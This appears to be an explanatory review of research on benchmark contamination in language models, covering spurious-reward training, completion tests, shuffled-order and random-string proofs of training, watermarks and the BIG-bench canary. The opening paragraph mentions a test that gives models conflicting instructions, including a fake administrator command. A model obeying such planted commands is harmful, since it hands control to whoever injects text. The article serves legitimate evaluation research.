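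Every model scored lower when the problem included a conflicting instruction, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. This test measures which instruction a model follows more than whether it can do the math. On unanswerable questions, the models usually detected missing essential information. But when the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored 7% to 8%, because they usually carried out the arithmetic and gave a number. This error, like the subtraction of small kiwis, could come from extensive training on problems that always have an answer.

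*MGSM-Pro* (2026) applied the template method in nine languages and found that changing the digits still led to large drops in accuracy in many of those with little training text. New digits don't change the solution method in any language, so a model that solves the English variants but fails the same variants in another language probably has trouble reading the problem or working with numbers in that language.

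## Random arithmetic and the Qwen2.5 contamination dispute

Contamination can mislead researchers about a training method as well as about a model. In 2025, a Qwen2.5 math model improved when it was trained with random rewards instead of the usual rewards for correct answers. One explanation is that the model had already memorized the test problems, so almost any training would help it produce the answers. To check this, researchers repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized.

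### Rewards that ignore the answer

Developers often improve a model's math with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried rewards that had less and less to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

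| Solutions that earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Each solution with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly failed to improve with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Qwen2.5's gains also shrank on new problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are too recent to be in any of the models' training text, the rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, though each competition has only 30 problems.

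Shao and colleagues proposed instead that random rewards strengthen useful habits from pretraining. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Without the extra training, making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only a model that is good at it.

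Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though they should push a solution's probability up as often as down. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Once the probability drifts outside the allowed range, only pushes back toward the range count. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with probability 0.5 can drift above 0.6 or below 0.4, so the corrections roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. That token can drift out only at the bottom, where the corrections always raise it, so whatever the model was already likely to write becomes more likely.

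### Completing problems from their openings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that some of the answers the model was already likely to write were memorized. They gave models the first part of a test problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening as a question about divisors.

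The table shows the results when models saw the first 60% of each problem. A completion counts only if it matches the missing text exactly, and an answer counts if it is correct for the original problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed | Llama3.1-8B, completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered | Llama3.1-8B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 1.2% |
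| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

This is direct evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorized much of MATH-500. Skill at math doesn't enable a model to predict the numbers in the second half of a sentence it has not seen, and Qwen's ability to do so disappears on the two newest benchmarks.

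The completion columns are better evidence than the answer columns. The base model Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems in this setup, so its 2.4% on partial ones means little. The instruction-trained version solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the partial ones, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess an answer from an incomplete problem. Given 80% of the text, the base Llama model completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, which suggests that endings can sometimes be guessed too, unless it had also memorized some of the problems.

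A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, but Qwen3-14B, the version with further training, completed only 7.4%. The further training probably made the model more likely to answer a problem instead of continuing its text, without removing the problem from its memory.

### A generator of random calculations

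Memorized test items don't prove that memory caused the gain from random rewards. For that, Wu and colleagues wanted problems that no model could have memorized. Their generator, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It builds longer expressions by joining two shorter ones with a randomly chosen +, −, × or ÷. The team produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 operations. This one has five:

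45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A model hardly ever gets all those decimals right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would be 0 nearly every time. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

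For the problem above, an answer of 8,585 scores 0.4999 and an answer of 8,586 scores 0.9998. A model could reach 8,586 by adding the two squares and ignoring the other four operations, so a high score does not always mean the model did the whole calculation.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 for training and 300 for testing.

| Reward | Result |
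|---|---|
| Correct | Steady improvement, past the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model |
| Random | Unstable, with small gains at most on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones |
| Inverted, so that worse answers earn more | Rapid collapse |

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if random rewards worked because Qwen is strong at math, they should also work on uncontaminated problems. Random rewards failed on those problems, so the team ruled out mathematical strength and concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

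### What else changed along with the contamination

The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than whether the model has seen it.

MATH-500 and RandomCalculation test different skills. MATH-500 problems require a model to find a method, and the numbers are usually manageable. RandomCalculation gives the method, but is difficult because the model must carry long decimals through many steps. A habit such as setting up the problem in Python could help a lot on MATH-500 and very little on RandomCalculation.

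The prompt format also affects scores. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without its official chat template, the fixed wording placed around a user's message, and 50.6% with it. Shao and colleagues' model started at 49.4% with the official system prompt and reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, so the training may mostly have undone the harm from an unfamiliar format. Shao and colleagues also found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the score substantially. The model therefore had over 20 points to gain on MATH-500 without learning any math. Nothing suggests that it had as much to gain on ten-step calculations, where most errors are probably arithmetic.

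Wu and colleagues offer two more arguments for memory, but neither distinguishes it from confidence. First, they use the clipping account themselves, noting that the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers and more scattered probabilities to those in its ten-step calculations. But clipping would favor a high-probability token whether the model had memorized it or worked it out. Second, they found that the model's MATH-500 solutions changed less during random-reward training than its ten-step calculations. Similarity, where 1 means identical wording, was 0.60 for MATH-500 and 0.25 for the calculations. With correct rewards it was 0.56 and 0.19, so the difference comes mostly from the type of problem.

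A fairer test would use clean problems that the model is already reasonably good at. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found such problems in KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. No model they checked could complete its Operation or Puzzle problems from partial text.

| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
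| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Puzzle | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Puzzle | 2.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% |

On Operation, random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards work when a model can already do the task, which they measure by whether at least one of several attempts is correct. This rule is only approximate, since random rewards lowered Qwen's score on BBH, another reasoning test, from 45.2% to 32.7%. But the Operation results are hard to explain by contamination.

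*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also links the gains to model strength, and argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. The lack of overlap is a weaker defense, because the suspected contamination is in the test problems. Training on new problems could still make a model better at producing memorized answers to a contaminated test.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that leaked answers are unnecessary. The study used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more task-focused text. Both copies then learned from exactly the same written solutions and random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

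| Who wrote the solutions | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, a later copy of the model improved from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training questions contained no problem to solve, so the model can't have been recalling answers to them. Some runs probably happened to strengthen a skill that the model already had but was not yet using reliably.

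The average gains were much smaller than those in the best runs. Random rewards are unreliable and help only occasionally, which also fits the unstable training on RandomCalculation. The later model's extra training text may have included many similar problems, so these results rule out memorized answers but not the effect of extensive training on such problems.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It does seem settled that Qwen2.5 memorized much of MATH-500 and that random rewards can help without memorized answers. No one yet knows how much of the 21-point gain came from memory.

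### A retrieval circuit

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for where Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves memorized answers. They took internal activity from a version trained on spurious rewards and copied it into the original model, one layer at a time, to find where this restored the trained version's correct answers. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the memorized answer and that the layers from 21 on adapt to that signal. The effect was stronger in the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, than in the attention heads. They found no similar pattern in Llama.

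To test this, they put the original MLP weights back into layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on MATH-500 problems that they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy by 6 points. On problems from LiveMathBench, the clean benchmark, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they changed.

These experiments show that layers 18 to 20 matter for the improvement, but they don't show that the improvement comes from recall. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterward. This definition would also include problems the model solved because it had switched to Python or learned the answer format. They used MinervaMath as a second contaminated benchmark, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the model could complete almost none of its problems. The original model also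 scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires it to have got them wrong.

The circuit's measured effect is modest too. Weakening or strengthening ten selected neurons in layer 18 changed accuracy by about 4 points either way. In a more targeted test, a detector triggered suppression of the circuit on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, but on none of 100 LiveMathBench problems and none of the 30 from the 2025 AIME. With suppression, the model got 19 of the 128 problems wrong. Either the other 109 answers don't depend on memory, or the intervention failed to suppress much of it.

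### Answers without reasoning

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, test for memory using only a model's answers. They force the model to give its final answer at once, for example by starting its reply with the words that introduce the answer. A model that has memorized the answer doesn't need the steps. Some models can also solve a problem without writing anything down, so the method compares each original with a matched twin:

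| Version | Height of the stack | Pages per inch | Number of books | Pages per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about Jack's books | 12 inches | 80 | 6 | 160 |
| Reworded, about Maria's | 12 inches | 80 | 6 | 160 |
| Twin, about Emily's notebooks | 15 inches | 90 | 5 | 270 |

The numbers in each twin have the same order of magnitude as those in the original problem, which limits the problem with number size that affected GSM-Symbolic. Lan and colleagues checked the method on the MATH training problems, which the developers of both models below said they had used, and on GSM1k, which was released too late to have been in either model's training data. The scores are for answers given without reasoning.

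| Model and problems | Originals | Reworded | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Both models did far better on problems they had trained on than on the twins of those problems, but did no better on unseen problems than on their twins. Rewording would defeat a test that looks for exact text, but Qwen kept most of its advantage on reworded problems. Comparing problems with their twins is much cleaner than comparing MATH-500 with RandomCalculation, because the skill, format and difficulty stay nearly the same.

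When the models could write out their reasoning, their scores on the originals and twins were statistically indistinguishable. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning hides memorization. The result also means that memorizing a problem can leave a model's score unchanged if the model could have solved the problem anyway. A gap between originals and twins when models answer without reasoning is therefore good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't measure how much a normal benchmark score is inflated.

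They convert the size of the gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a confidence of 0.89. The formula assumes even odds of contamination beforehand and uses the strongest evidence that the p-value could represent, so the true probability may be lower. Some tests based on shuffled test sets can provide an exact error rate, but this confidence is not an error rate.

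### Planting MATH in the training text

The surest way to measure the effect of contamination is to contaminate the training data deliberately. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with solutions.

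Up to 10 copies hardly changed the scores, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, and came close to 100% with the most copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the largest model never scored above 0.04%, however many copies it had been trained on, so all of its apparent ability was memory of exact text.

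The memorization was also fragile. These scores came from always choosing the most probable next token. When tokens were sampled according to their probabilities instead, the score after 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, since one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. Further training on the separate MATH training set, which should help on the test, made the more heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions.

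Wu, Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show a milder version of this fragility. Adding some randomness to the choice of tokens lowered the model's accuracy on complete MATH-500 problems from 72.2% to 68.5%. The drop was larger, from 53.6% to 45.5%, when the model saw only the first 60% of each problem and so depended more on memory.

The thresholds may not carry over to Qwen. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is about 20 times the size of their largest model. But training on fresh text weakened the effect, and Qwen trained on far more of it. The small models also could not solve MATH problems without memorizing them, so any correct answer had to come from memory. Qwen can solve many of these problems, so its correct answers may involve both memory and problem solving.

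## Shuffled test sets and planted random strings as evidence of training

A model that does much better on test problems than on closely matched new problems has probably seen the test problems before. Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a test set also needs to know how often a model that wasn't trained on it would show the same gap. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model without the test set, which outsiders can't do. A dataset's owner can avoid the need for retraining by making a random choice before publishing the data. A model that has never seen the published data can match that choice only by chance, and the owner can calculate the probability of a match.

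### The order of the items

The order of items in a test set is often arbitrary. A dataset is called exchangeable if every ordering of its items was equally likely. A model that never saw an exchangeable test set should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders, but a model trained on the file may do so because it has learned which item follows which.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test that needs only log-probabilities. The tester joins all the items into one long text, measures its log-probability in the published order, and then does the same for m random orders. If the model never saw the file, the published order is just one more random order. Its rank among the m + 1 orders is then equally likely to be anything from first to last. If b of the shuffles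 have a higher log-probability than the published order, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

For a model that was not trained on the test set, the published order ranks in the top k with probability k/(m + 1). A tester who reports contamination only when p is at most 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag such a model at most 5% of the time.

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, which occurs when the model ranks the published order above every shuffle. Stronger memorization can't lower it further, because even a model that wasn't trained on the file has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking the published order first. A p-value of 2 × 10^-11 would take about 50 billion shuffles, each requiring the model to process the whole file.

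Oren and colleagues therefore developed a sharded version. The tester cuts the file into blocks of consecutive items, called shards, and shuffles the items only within each shard. For each shard, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

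Suppose there are 50 blocks, with an average difference of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 5. Then t = 2 / (5/√50) = 2.8, and p is about 0.003. If the average difference were 5 nats, p would be about 3 in a billion with the same number of shuffles. The published order also only needs to score higher than the average shuffle, rather than nearly all of them. This helps because a model may assign some orders higher probability for unrelated reasons, such as near-duplicate items being adjacent. The drawbacks are that the error rate is approximate rather than exact and that the proof assumes the items are independent draws from one source.

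### Detection power and an audit

To measure how much exposure the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets in the training text. They shuffled each test set first, so the examples within it were exchangeable by construction. The permutation test used 100 shuffles.

| Planted test set | Items | Copies | Permutation p | Sharded p |
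|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | Too small to compute |
| Four others | 544 to 1,533 | 50 or 100 | 0.009 | Too small to compute |

Neither version of the test could detect a test set that appeared only once in the training data, but both could when it appeared ten times. In a second training run with one to seven copies, some test sets became detectable at two copies, and the threshold was around four. Judging by the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues contaminated, the test can detect exposure too slight to raise scores much.

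Oren and colleagues then audited four public models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, and found little sign of contamination. On GSM8K, for example, the p-values ran from 0.51 to 0.77. The lowest p-value in the audit was 0.001, for Mistral on the science questions of ARC-Easy. With no contamination, the chance of at least one p-value that low in the audit's 31 tests is about 3%, so this is weak evidence that Mistral trained on ARC-Easy.

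### Files with a meaningful order, and models that never learned it

The guarantee fails if the published order carries information. If a file numbers its items, for example, or keeps questions about the same passage together, a model that has never seen the file could still assign the published order a higher probability. This happened with MMLU, a collection of 57 files of multiple-choice questions. Oren and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature, so neither model had trained on MMLU. For 14 of the 57 files, the test wrongly flagged at least one of the two models as having trained on the file.

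They dropped those 14 files and combined the p-values for the other 43, which gave 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.011 for Mistral-7B and 0.362 for Pythia-1.4B. They don't regard the two low values as proof, because other files could have a meaningful order that didn't show up with the two control models. Creators of new test sets can avoid this problem by shuffling the items once before publishing and saying that they did so.

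The order test can also miss heavy contamination. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B for 36 passes, each on one of three test sets in English or one of seven other languages. The order test gave a p-value below 0.05 for only three of the 48 contaminated models.

Six of the 48 models had trained on the English test sets. They scored between 39% and 64% on those sets before this training and between 92% and 98% after it. The test detected two of the six, both trained on the math benchmark MathQA, with p-values below one in a million. For the other four, p ranged from 0.14 to 0.61. The third detection was among the 42 models trained on translations, where a 5% error rate would produce about two false alarms by chance.

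The four missed models probably learned the items but not their order. Too little exposure can't explain the misses, because thirty-six passes is far more than the four or so copies that Oren and colleagues needed. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) note in *STAMP Your Content* that the test depends on the model processing large parts of the file together during training. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) point out in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that shuffling the items before training removes the evidence. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the test set.

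Yao and colleagues tried to catch such cases by making the questions easier. They replaced each question's wrong choices with correct answers to other questions, which usually make no sense there. The original LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to 90.1% with this change. The version trained on MMLU fell from 98.0% to 81.0%, presumably because it had memorized every choice as a correct answer, and the version trained on a French translation fell from 79.2% to 36.5%.

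This method detects contamination that the order test misses, but its error rate is unknown. Yao and colleagues list Phi-2 as possibly contaminated because its MMLU score rose by only 1.2 points, from 23.8% to 25.0%. Both scores are about what guessing among four choices would give, so Phi-2 may have been unable to handle the question format.

### Why ordinary membership tests can't bound false accusations

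The owner of a news archive or a novel usually has no list of items to shuffle. Membership inference means using a model's behavior to determine whether a text was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests cannot provide convincing evidence against a commercial model. To know what loss is unusual, the accuser would have to train models on the same data without the text, but the data are secret and the training is too expensive.

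Researchers have instead compared the text with others that cannot be in the model's training data. Articles published after the model's cutoff date are easy to find, but they mention later events and cover different topics, so the loss may differ for those reasons. Articles from just after the cutoff resemble those from just before it, but they are a fair comparison only for texts published shortly before the cutoff, and the developer may have last collected that source a year before the cutoff. An author could use unpublished drafts, but a finished text is more polished than its drafts, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason alone.

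Even well-matched comparison texts can't establish the false positive rate, because they show how one model scores other texts, not how models that never trained on the disputed text would score it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all such models would happen to predict well, while predicting every comparison text poorly. The estimated false positive rate would be zero, when the true rate is 50%.

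These tests also detect little when the comparison is careful. Rastogi and colleagues found that five standard membership tests did no better than guessing at distinguishing texts in the training data from reworded versions of the same texts.

### Ranking a random string

Zhang and colleagues show that the accuser can bound the error rate by choosing part of the text at random. Suppose the owner draws one string from a set of N equally likely strings and publishes it. Later, the owner ranks all N strings by a model's loss, lowest first, and accuses the developer if the published string is among the top k. The probability of accusing an innocent model is then at most k/N:

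1. Take any model whose training did not depend on which string the owner drew. Its ranking of the N strings would have been the same whatever the draw.
2. At most k strings can be in the top k places.
3. The draw was uniform, so it landed on one of those strings with probability at most k/N.
4. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models the developer might have trained.

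The accuser doesn't need to know anything about the training data or the training method. A model that wasn't trained on the owner's data may well assign oddly high probabilities to some of the strings, but the owner's random draw is no more likely to pick those strings than any others.

For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit identifier to an article, so that N is a billion. If the model ranks the published identifier first, the bound is one in a billion. If it ranks the identifier 40,000th, the bound is 0.00004, which is still strong evidence even though nobody could get the model to write the number out. An accuser who accepts a 1% error rate could accuse whenever the identifier ranked in the top ten million.

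Computing a billion losses would be slow, so the owner can instead compare the identifier with 999 others drawn at random. The p-value then can't go below 1/1,000, just as 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/100. Shuffling a test set is a special case of this method, with orderings in place of strings.

The bound requires that the draw was uniform and that its result did not reach the model by another route. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because many web pages, including Wikipedia articles, are about Harry Potter. The rank would show that the name had influenced the training data, not that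 the novels were in it. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code avoids this problem because hardly anyone will quote it.

### Watermarks in text

A random string that appears only once in the training data would rarely leave a measurable trace in a large model. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) therefore inserts the same random string into many documents in a collection. The tester then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings of the same length.

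They trained small models on 100 million tokens to find out what makes a watermark detectable. Adding the string to more documents lowered the loss on it, but with little further effect after about 200 documents. Longer strings were also easier to detect because their loss is averaged over more characters. This average varies less from one random string to another, so a low value stands out more. Watermarks became harder to detect as the training text grew, but remained easy to detect if the model grew too.

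Wei and colleagues also tested a watermark that replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. The stronger version makes a separate random choice for each word in the vocabulary. It was about as detectable as a random string of 20 characters, but the watermarks weakened one another when several owners used the method independently.

Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using strings that were already in its training data. These were hashes from StackExchange posts, which are long, random-looking codes that a program computes from a file. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. A news site with a few hundred articles could easily reach that number, but the author of a single essay could not.

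These watermarks can damage a test set. When Rastogi and colleagues applied the look-alike letters to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 68.9% to 44.3%, because the altered words break into unfamiliar tokens. Their own method, STAMP, hides the random choice in the wording. A language model rewrites each question several times, with a different secret key for each version. At every step, the key selects a random part of the vocabulary and steers the model toward those tokens. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. If a model assigns consistently higher probability to the public wording than to the private ones, it has probably trained on the public version.

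Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy each of four rewritten test sets. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. Llama-3-8B scored 66.3% on the rewritten TriviaQA, close to its accuracy on the original.

STAMP's error rate is less certain than the bound for a random string. Huang and colleagues ran it on uncontaminated models with many different keys and found that it could give false alarms more often than its stated rate. A likely reason is that STAMP uses a t-test across questions, although it randomizes the key rather than the questions. If a model happens to assign higher probability to the tokens that one key favors, it will assign higher probability to that key's version of many questions at once. Ranking the public version of the whole test set against five private versions would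 give an exact error rate, but the p-value could never be below 1/6.

Huang and colleagues designed a watermark that has an exact error rate and works even when the tester can see only a model's output. They draw 250 random pairs of fairly common words and have GPT-5 slightly edit a dataset's questions so that the words in each pair appear in the same question more often. To test a model, they ask it to write 20,000 questions and check which pairs occur together more often than in the original dataset.

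The words allow about 200,000 pairs. Suppose 2% of them pass this check. If a model was not trained on the secret pairs, its output does not depend on which pairs the owner drew, so about five of the 250 secret pairs should pass. Fifteen or more would pass only about once in 5,000 draws.

In 60 trials with four models fine-tuned on 1,000 watermarked questions, the method detected the watermark 58 times at the 5% level. When the questions made up 0.7% of the fine-tuning text, the two larger models still showed a significant signal, but the two smaller ones did not. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on pretraining, where the questions would usually make up a much smaller share of the text.

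*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes hiding rare words, invented phrases and code comments in documents, and reports good detection in 36,000 trials. But the trials used a simulator that draws log-probabilities from one distribution for models that didn't train on the documents and from a shifted one for models that did. Weinberg chose the size of the shift from earlier research, so the results mostly reflect that choice and are weak evidence that the method would work on a real model.

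### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known planted string has a different purpose, which is to help developers find test files and remove them from training data. It is a fixed random string, called a canary, in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from 2022. Other benchmarks and posts about evaluations later included the same string.

Several models can nevertheless reproduce it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concluded from Gemini 3 Pro's ability to reproduce the string that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

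Google says it doesn't filter by the canary string. According to the later post, Dave Orr confirmed that Google uses other methods to remove benchmarks. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said the filter looks for text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present, and called this stronger than filtering by canary. The post's author thinks it is weaker, because it could miss benchmarks Google didn't think of, or ornithologists discussing the answer to a question about hummingbirds. The commenter replied that the filter should catch such discussions.

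Filtering by questions can remove copies that lack the canary. But the two filters don't conflict, and the commenter would prefer to use both.

Anthropic did use both for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the model's system card, and the model still learned the string. Some copies may have stayed in the training data because of unusual formatting, which Anthropic gives as a reason that evaluation documents in general did. It found reworded AIME problems, official solutions and model-written answers still in the data.

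Anthropic began investigating after the model gave correct answers that did not follow from its reasoning. In one case, the model arrived at the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which was the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorization. But the model's only mistake was to subtract 1 at the end. Without that, the fraction is 27904/32768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. So the model might have worked out the answer without writing down the last steps. The leaked solutions in the training data are better evidence of memorization than the transcript.

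Keeping the questions from the developer altogether is more secure. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside organizations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on questions that cryptography hides from the company.

### What a model's knowledge of the canary proves

If a model without web access writes out the BIG-bench canary string, it has almost certainly trained on a page containing it, because there are more than 10^36 strings of that form, too many to guess from. Which page it trained on is much less clear. As *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes, the string also appears in other posts, many of which contain no test items. A model can learn the canary from what people have written about it, just as it can learn the name Harry Potter without training on the books.

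Reproducing test items is better evidence that a model was exposed to them than knowing the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which GPT-4's base model had to recall the code of 19 BIG-bench tasks. It reproduced large parts of four, including one on simple arithmetic. This is direct evidence of exposure to those four tasks, much like Qwen2.5's completion of MATH-500 problems from their openings. The model's knowledge of the canary doesn't establish whether it was exposed to the other 15.

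Exposure to test items can inflate a model's scores considerably. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), 8 contaminated training steps out of 10,000 raised the scores of models with a billion parameters by about 10 points, even when the questions were formatted differently than in training. But a few copies may change nothing, so evidence of exposure doesn't prove that scores are inflated. A tester still has to compare scores on the original items with scores on fresh ones.

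A model that can't reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the test. Some copies of the questions may lack the string, and reworded or equivalent questions usually lack it. If a developer removes every page containing the canary, the model won't be able to reproduce it, even if other copies of the questions remain in the training data.

The canary is weak evidence partly because it has to be public. Developers can filter by a string only if they know it, and a well-known string soon appears on pages unrelated to the test. A string meant to prove training should stay obscure. Benchmark authors could use the public canary for filtering and also add a different, unpublicized random string to each file. A model that ranked one of those strings far above its alternatives would have trained on that file or a copy of it.

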